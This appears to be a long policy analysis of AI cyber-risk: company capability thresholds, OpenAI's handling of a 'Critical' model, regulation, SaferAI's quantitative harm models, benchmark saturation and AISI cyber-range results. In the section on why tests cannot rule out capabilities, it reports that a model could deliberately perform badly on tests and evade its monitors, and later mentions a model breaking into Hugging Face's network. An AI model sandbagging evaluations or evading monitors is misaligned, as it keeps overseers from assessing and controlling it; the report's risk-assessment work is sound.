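According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds describe some version of a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out whole attacks by itself. Nearly every company also treats a model's ability to find previously unknown flaws as a major marker. The companies' frameworks contain much less about what a model would add to a skilled, well-funded group, although such groups could do the most damage.

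Four of the companies in the table define their thresholds by what the model can do, while Meta starts from the harm it wants to prevent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Meta's 2025 framework gets from a harm to a test. For the outcome in the table, the scenario is a fully automated attack that holds a company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets, for much less than the black market would charge. Meta then identifies the ability that would make this attack possible, which is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

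Meta's method therefore also ends in a capability test, but outsiders can see why the test matters, and Meta can replace a test that is no longer useful without redefining the danger. Starting from outcomes also led Meta to include widespread economic damage from automated scams, which would cover cases like the dating apps in the previous section if the losses were large enough. The other four companies' cyber thresholds are about breaking into computers. However, a realistic scenario is hard to define and even harder to test.

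Jackson and colleagues complain that industry thresholds typically aren't based on specific threat models, and propose using probabilistic models to link tests to harm. In the case of the fraud ring, for example, two careful companies could run the same test and get the same score, but disagree about whether to act because they have different attackers and targets in mind.

### What happened at OpenAI's highest threshold

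OpenAI has one level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

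OpenAI reached this point sooner than it had planned for. One of its models scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another scored 76% on it in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September and released the model two days later, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

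The threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model with tools, and delayed parts of its development and release. It separately paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI never stopped all work on the model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that it was still planning the update on 18 August. OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards a Critical model needed and whether Astra had them.

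Classifying Astra as Critical also required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, but the expert assessments in OpenAI's announcement covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI was probably right to treat that as enough, since waiting for proof about many more systems would have been reckless. However, another company could look at similar evidence and call its model High.

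OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause makes some sense, because a company's safeguards achieve less when attackers can use someone else's model. But if several companies had such clauses, each could use the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

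### What governments ask for, and how the frameworks score

The American standards agency NIST drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It covers much the same steps, recommending that developers list the actors and kinds of misuse that concern them, estimate a model's abilities before building it, decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable, measure the risk, and keep collecting evidence of misuse after release.

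The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and to test models with about as much elicitation as realistic attackers could manage. The code names four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets tiers for all four. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

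California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since violations of vague commitments are hard to prove.

The same study, published in December 2025 by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they lead to harm, and 17% for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting measurable indicators. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

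A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, the lowest figure for any part of the assessment. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but some of the methods for measuring risk may not exist yet. The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI took its criteria from a standard that some of its own staff had helped to write, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. Still, the low marks for measurable limits are consistent with the disagreements in the fraud-ring table, where most of the verdicts depend on an undefined word.

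### Why a test cannot rule a capability out

In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to solve the problem soon. A model that succeeds at a task has proved it can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers asked badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too early. OpenAI accepts this and treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

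Small numbers of tests also limit what a developer can conclude. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 100 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of failing all 100 times, so the developer cannot confidently rule out that rate. Yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting in, the developer would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

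A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when testers gave Astra adversarial instructions to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra ignores safety limits more often than its predecessor, but this result means a low score and a clean monitoring record are no longer enough to show that a model lacks a capability.

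Anthropic reached a similar conclusion the same month as Krueger. After extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang reports that Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Anthropic has since described the attackers in that threshold more precisely, but this does not make the threshold any easier to rule out.

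Developers mainly respond to doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold by acting as though it has, rather than trying to prove that it is safe. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it tightened security before it was sure of the result. It also treats Astra as High for biology as a precaution, because three of the four tests came out above their indicative thresholds, though it acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This approach is sensible when the next set of safeguards is ready, although OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate security work. It does not help with a model already at the top level, because the framework has no higher set of safeguards to switch to.

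A more ambitious approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The evidence can show that safeguards would stop anyone from using a dangerous ability, even if the model has it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major training run of this kind. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A case that relies on safeguards must also show that they work, and testers face the same difficulty there, since a safeguard that has resisted every attack so far may fail against the next one.

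OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, from sealed-off training environments to monitoring after release. Layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them, and monitoring can catch misuse that the tests did not predict. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on monitoring after release, so if it treats an uncertain test result as a dangerous one, it has to keep the weights private.

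## Can test scores be turned into estimates of harm?

Most of the cyber thresholds in the previous section depend on an undefined word such as "severe" or "sophisticated". A dollar estimate would leave less room for interpretation. If a developer could show that a new AI model was likely to add $50 million a year to the cost of ransomware, a regulator could decide whether that was too much. Both could also ask how much of that added cost a given safeguard would prevent.

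SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, has made one of the first serious attempts to estimate harm from test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that each turn scores in hacking tests into an estimate of damage per year.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Each risk model uses the same formula:

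expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product. If an attack has *n* necessary steps, then

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | all earlier steps)

where the vertical bar means "given". The condition matters because an intruder who has already got through the first steps has probably found a weak network, which makes the next step more likely to work too.

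Suppose, with invented figures, that ten criminal groups each make 100 attempts a year. An attempt has five steps with a 60% chance each, and a success costs the victim $500,000. The chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the groups succeed about 78 times a year and do $39 million of damage. An AI model then raises the chance for two of the steps to 80%, which raises the chance of success to about 14%. If the model also lets each group make 200 attempts a year, the damage comes to $138 million, about 3.6 times the original figure.

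Murray and colleagues also calculate how much of an increase each factor explains. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, which for a simple product like this one amounts to comparing logarithms. In the example, the extra attempts account for 55% of the increase, which a test of hacking skill alone would miss, and the two improved steps account for the other 45%.

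### Filling in one scenario

The most fully documented risk model covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people at OC3, the level of a well-known criminal gang. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, lock the firm's files and demand money. The table shows the baseline, which assumes that AI gives the attackers no real help.

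| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given separately for each step |
| Ransom per success, averaged over firms that pay and firms that refuse | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

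Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine uncertain steps. The hardest steps for the attacker are running malicious code (50%), getting in (60%), spreading to other machines (65%) and gaining administrator rights (70%).

Some of these values rest on long chains of guesswork. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then kept the 40% that attack firms of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and lock data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. They settled on 200 attempts a year after estimating 150 from staff time, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 by assuming that a gang needs about one payout a month to stay motivated.

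The result does pass one rough check. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

### From a test score to a changed factor

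No dataset shows how many more gangs will appear when AI models get better at hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. A typical question was how likely a step in an attack would be to succeed if the attacker had an AI model that could do every test task up to a given difficulty.

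The tasks came from two benchmarks, which served as the key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench is built from real software flaws whose finders had been paid rewards. The researchers picked these two from more than 20 candidates, partly because AI models still scored far below perfect on them.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. According to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-firm scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. They also used these simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare them with the humans. One human expert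 checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

The researchers then put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and the probabilities for each quantity depend on its causes. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to factors such as the chance of each step and the number of groups. To get a total, the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

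### What the nine risk models found

The simulated experts estimated the effect of the best AI available in late 2025, compared with no AI.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive emails that redirect a firm's payments | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
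| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a smaller firm | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

Damage did not rise more steadily for either weak or strong attackers. The cause of the increase also varied. For data theft with bought passwords, AI led to many more attempts but did not improve each attempt's odds of success. The paper's results section lists five stages of an attack where AI made the most difference: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines and doing the final damage. The summary lists only getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, and in some scenarios AI helped little or not at all even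 with these.

The two decreases are hard to believe. The simulated experts argued that late-2025 tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but a skilled attacker can stop using a bad tool. Murray and colleagues found a second cause in how they calculate averages. For quantities such as the number of groups, they add the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divide by six. If the baseline range is 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 5 and 15 but keeps the most likely value at 10, the average drops to 10 and the estimated harm falls by about a quarter.

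The paper's appendix gives the simulated experts' estimates for the small-firm scenario in dollars. The outer columns show the 5th and 95th percentiles of the random draws.

| AI available to attackers | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

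The first row's closeness to the $102 million baseline does not mean that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of most likely values, which can be quite different from the most likely total from random draws. The two rows of the table can be compared with each other. The width of the ranges is more important. In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one, so a regulator who set a limit of $500 million a year could not tell whether attackers with late-2025 AI were above or below it.

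Human experts expected much more harm than the simulated experts did. The two mostly agreed about the chance of each step, with an average gap of 6% and none above 15%. But the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the numbers of groups and attempts and the damage per success are each 70% lower, the total is 97% lower. The human and simulated estimates of the increase in total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Nobody knows which are closer to the truth, but if the human estimates are, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

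The human estimates also show how AI can move a bottleneck. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines when attackers have no AI, and late-2025 AI reverses the order. This could help a firm decide what to protect, but the experts' most likely baseline values for the chance of success, 70% for administrator rights and 65% for spreading, make spreading the bigger obstacle even without AI. The order probably differs because the range for administrator rights stretches down to 25%, which pulls its average below that of spreading. The ranking therefore depends on how low the experts thought the chance of gaining administrator rights could be, and there is little data on that.

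### AI models have caught up with the tests

Murray and colleagues based their late-2025 level on a Claude model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI system that solved five BountyBench tasks.

To turn the second result into a level, the researchers had AI models rank 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The five tasks the system had solved ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a hypothetical AI model whose abilities differed from those of the real one.

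By the middle of 2026, scores on many of the tests first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. A summary of that article on jc-aiwiki lists Cybench among the tests that Mythos Preview had essentially completed. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now last for months.

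The best AI has gone from the late-2025 level to the top of the scale on Cybench. Its progress on BountyBench is harder to judge because the public results already left out newer AI models when SaferAI did the study. The late-2025 level was therefore probably too low even then. The estimates of harm depend much more on BountyBench, which is used to estimate the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of getting in. Cybench is used for later steps and the damage per attack. Based on the simulated experts' figures, the most likely yearly damage with today's AI would be between $103 million and $196 million, and the human experts' figures would make it higher.

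The risk models cannot estimate the harm from AI whose abilities exceed what the two benchmarks can measure. SaferAI's researchers agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably the risk models' main limitation. They say they are working to add simulated company networks, records of how AI models carried out tasks, and databases of incidents. They have also begun applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

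### From an estimate to a limit

Jackson and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers whose analysis of company thresholds appeared in the previous section, have proposed a different use for Bayesian networks. SaferAI uses them to estimate how much damage to expect from a particular kind of attack, whereas Jackson and colleagues would estimate the probability that an AI model pushes harm past the limit of what society has decided to accept. A high enough probability would trigger a response, which might be an audit or a pause in deployment.

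Their test case is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They consider how AI makes messages more realistic, improves the choice of victims, automates infrastructure and increases volume, as well as how defenders use AI to block such messages. They then turn these observations into measurable variables that could be connected in a network.

A small invented network shows what this adds. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can write personalised messages as well as a professional fraudster. They put the chance of losses above the agreed limit at 50% if it can and 10% if it cannot, which makes the overall chance 22%. The developer then runs a test that a model with this ability passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 20% of the time. The new model passes, which raises the chance that it has the ability from 30% to 66%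 and the chance of excessive losses from 22% to 36%. If the agreed trigger for action is 25%, the developer has to act.

The developer might persuade email companies to install better filters, which cut the chance of excessive losses to 20% if the AI model is capable and 5% if it is not. The overall chance falls to 15%, below the trigger, although the model is as capable as before. A threshold based only on capability could not reflect the effect of the filters.

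Bayesian networks have limits too. A quantity with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, and somebody has to supply them all. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop. This makes phishing hard to model, because better filters lead criminals to change their messages, and the new messages lead companies to change their filters.

### Are the numbers worth having?

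The group had only nine experts, and some of them did not handle their uncertainty well. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

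Small errors also multiply across a long chain of steps. If the experts overestimate the probability of each of nine steps by a tenth, their estimate of the attack's overall chance of success will be about 2.4 times too high. Breaking an attack into more steps makes each question easier to answer but gives errors more chances to compound.

Treating every step as necessary can instead make the estimate too low. The ransomware scenario covers only gangs that both steal the data and lock it, so an attempt that achieves only one counts as a failure. A real gang that manages only one can still demand money, and the extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 relied on theft alone. If either were enough, the paper's figures would give a success rate of about 10% instead of 6.4%, assuming that failure at one does not make failure at the other more likely. SaferAI could fix this because the method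 allows alternatives within a step, but each alternative would require asking the experts more questions.

Tests sometimes match factors very poorly. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve cryptography. They acknowledge it is not a good fit. The human experts disagreed more about this step than about most others, and several said they could not generalise from a hacking puzzle to a negotiation.

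A harder problem is that the four factors affect one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little, giving them 100 attempts that each have a 5% chance of success, or a lot, giving them 300 attempts at 15%. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 200, by the average chance of success, 10%, gives 20 successes. But the two cases give 5 and 45 successes, which average 25. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. The paper is based on a workshop of 22 experts and was written by members of both groups. Correcting the independence assumption takes a lot of work, because ten factors form 45 pairs and somebody would have to estimate how each pair is related.

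In the comments on SaferAI's account, a reader named Fabien argued that the approach might be worse than asking experts directly how much damage an AI model will do. An expert can account for the fact that profitable attacks attract more attackers, that victims who lose money improve their defences, and that criminals have already hit the easiest targets. The formula leaves these effects out. Fabien also objected to the claim that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every step but would disagree about the total, the risk model hides their disagreement.

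SaferAI's researchers replied that experts asked only for a total may each have a different attack in mind, so nobody can tell what they disagree about. They also cited three older studies in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, though they were unsure whether those results apply here. They accepted that fixed defences and attack rates were probably the biggest drawback of their method. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to check the detailed ones.

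The study's results support its main argument, that publishing explicit numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for the chance that each step would work. Some thought that better AI would bring many new gangs into the business. Others replied that the real barrier to entry was never technical, because one large ransomware operation had required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners, and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. A verdict such as "significant uplift" would not have revealed this dispute. Research on how criminals recruit might settle it, but more hacking tests would not. Even if it were settled, the range of estimates would still be wide, because all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

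SaferAI compares its work to the first probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, which the American regulator published in 1975 and partly rejected in 1979. That study had many faults, but it found that minor failures contributed more to the risk of an accident than the catastrophic ones that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, began with minor failures. The comparison is a fair argument for trying to estimate the harm from AI misuse. However, these estimates will probably go out of date much faster than those for reactors, because attackers, unlike reactor parts, look for new methods when developers block the old ones.

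For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures directly for decisions. The risk models are better suited to comparisons, such as working out which step a defender should strengthen or which benchmark is most informative about harm. They are least useful for attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift gives zero. An analyst would have to invent the number of future attempts.

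SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with what happened to real victims, and doing so will be difficult. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that reports of the same incident can differ widely on the damage and often do not record whether the attacker used AI. They add that data on attacks without AI will become scarce as AI use spreads unnoticed, so trials with volunteers may become the only way to measure uplift.

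## How well do cyber tests predict real attacks?

If a cyber test is useful for early warning, scores on it should rise before attackers become more capable. There are now enough tests and known attacks to compare the two, but only roughly, because many attacks are discovered late or never, whereas test results have exact dates.

### Four ways to measure hacking ability

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The test takes few resources and gives a clear result, but each task covers only one or two skills.

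Other tests use flaws from real software. Testers usually describe the flaw, and the model has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The highest possible score on these tests can be hard to work out. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. A model that scores 60% may therefore be close to the highest possible score.

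A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack in many steps. In AISI's The Last Ones, described earlier, the model attacks a company network in 32 steps. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

The fourth measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

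In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. Its latest estimate, from February 2026, is 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For general software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

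Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, they would take 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are too few to determine a time horizon, and AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

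If the time horizon doubles, that does not mean attacks will double. For an attack that takes 20 hours of expert work, raising the horizon from one hour to two, or from two to four, doesn't help an attacker who wants the model to do all of it, though each increase gives some help to an attacker who is willing to guide the model.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web (2026) reported that one had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 flaws in open-source software. The difference could reflect more searching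 as well as more ability.

Anthropic intended the restricted release described earlier, called Project Glasswing, to let selected organisations repair important software first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws it had found into exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

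AISI's own tests supported the claim of a large improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement from three to six could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five.

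Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release had caused no catastrophe. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, two abilities that people in the debate had treated as one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and those two did perform about equally well.

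The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge, because models already scored near the maximum on every public test of that ability. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. On curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

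XBOW, a security company, has published the closest thing to a comparison on equal terms. In its tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If Opus 4.6 missed 50 flaws out of 100 without the source code, Mythos Preview would miss 29. XBOW's benchmark is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm how it works. I think the gain in finding flaws was probably real, but nobody has shown how much it mattered outside tests. Epoch AI thinks the practical benefit lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can exploit a flaw can prove it exists, which saves people a lot of checking.

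### Did Mythos break into American classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ..." He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA).

Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that the agency had used Mythos to test its own networks in a controlled exercise. Social media posts had turned the remark into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA. An unnamed American official then gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours. Capacity added that this did not mean Mythos could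 exploit them in the same time.

The two accounts differ on whether Mythos broke in or only found weaknesses, a distinction Epoch AI had drawn. Warner was also passing on someone else's summary of a secret exercise. Even if Mythos did break in, it matters where the testers started, because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet and a foreign spy would first need a way to reach them. The exercise is good evidence that Mythos can find weaknesses in systems that professionals guard, but weak evidence about what an outside attacker could do.

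### From a simulated network to a defended one

AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted attack route for the model to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models took over the research part of the network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that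 no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. But this is only one network, and any mistake in its design affects every run. One such mistake, a misconfiguration, let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The table lists the main differences between the test and a real attack, mostly from AISI's caveats in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The last column is my judgement.

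| In the test | In a real attack | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI switched the models' safeguards off | Hosted models have safeguards, but stolen and open-weight ones may not | Overstates the danger from hosted models |
| Automated protection, but no security team | Many large organisations have people watching | Overstates the danger |
| The models started with access to internal systems | An outsider has to get in | Overstates the danger |
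| One built-in Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates | Varies | Overstates the danger to well-run networks |
| A small, tidy network with no real users | Old systems, forgotten accounts and staff who can be deceived | Probably understates the danger |
| No human help and a limited budget | Attackers can guide the model and spend more | Understates the danger |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do under the test conditions, but several of those conditions made the task easier, so the results don't establish a minimum for what the models would do to a defended company.

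The most important difference between these tests and real attacks is that the tests have no security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, but a test that records only success or failure gives both a perfect score. Suppose a real security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and stopping the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra would then finish about 20% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 1%. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, the chance of finishing would be 57%. Against defenders, greater speed can help an attacker more than greater skill, unless the faster attack is also easier to notice.

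The tests also measure only part of what an attack costs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur (OC1) operation would pay for five runs. But the $168 covers only computing. An attacker also has to obtain a model without working safeguards, choose a victim and turn the stolen access into money. For a spy service, getting caught may matter more than the money spent.

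The ranges also leave out most of the first step of an attack. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts or remote-access services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A simulated network without staff cannot test how well a model deceives people. The fraud ring in earlier examples struggled mainly with getting in, so a good score on a range that starts inside the network would be only partly relevant to it.

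The strongest evidence that these skills work on real networks came from an accident, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the model involved found new flaws by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it benefits when the threat looks serious, but OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in. The network belonged to another organisation and nobody had made it artificially easy for a test, although one success does not show how often a model would fail elsewhere.

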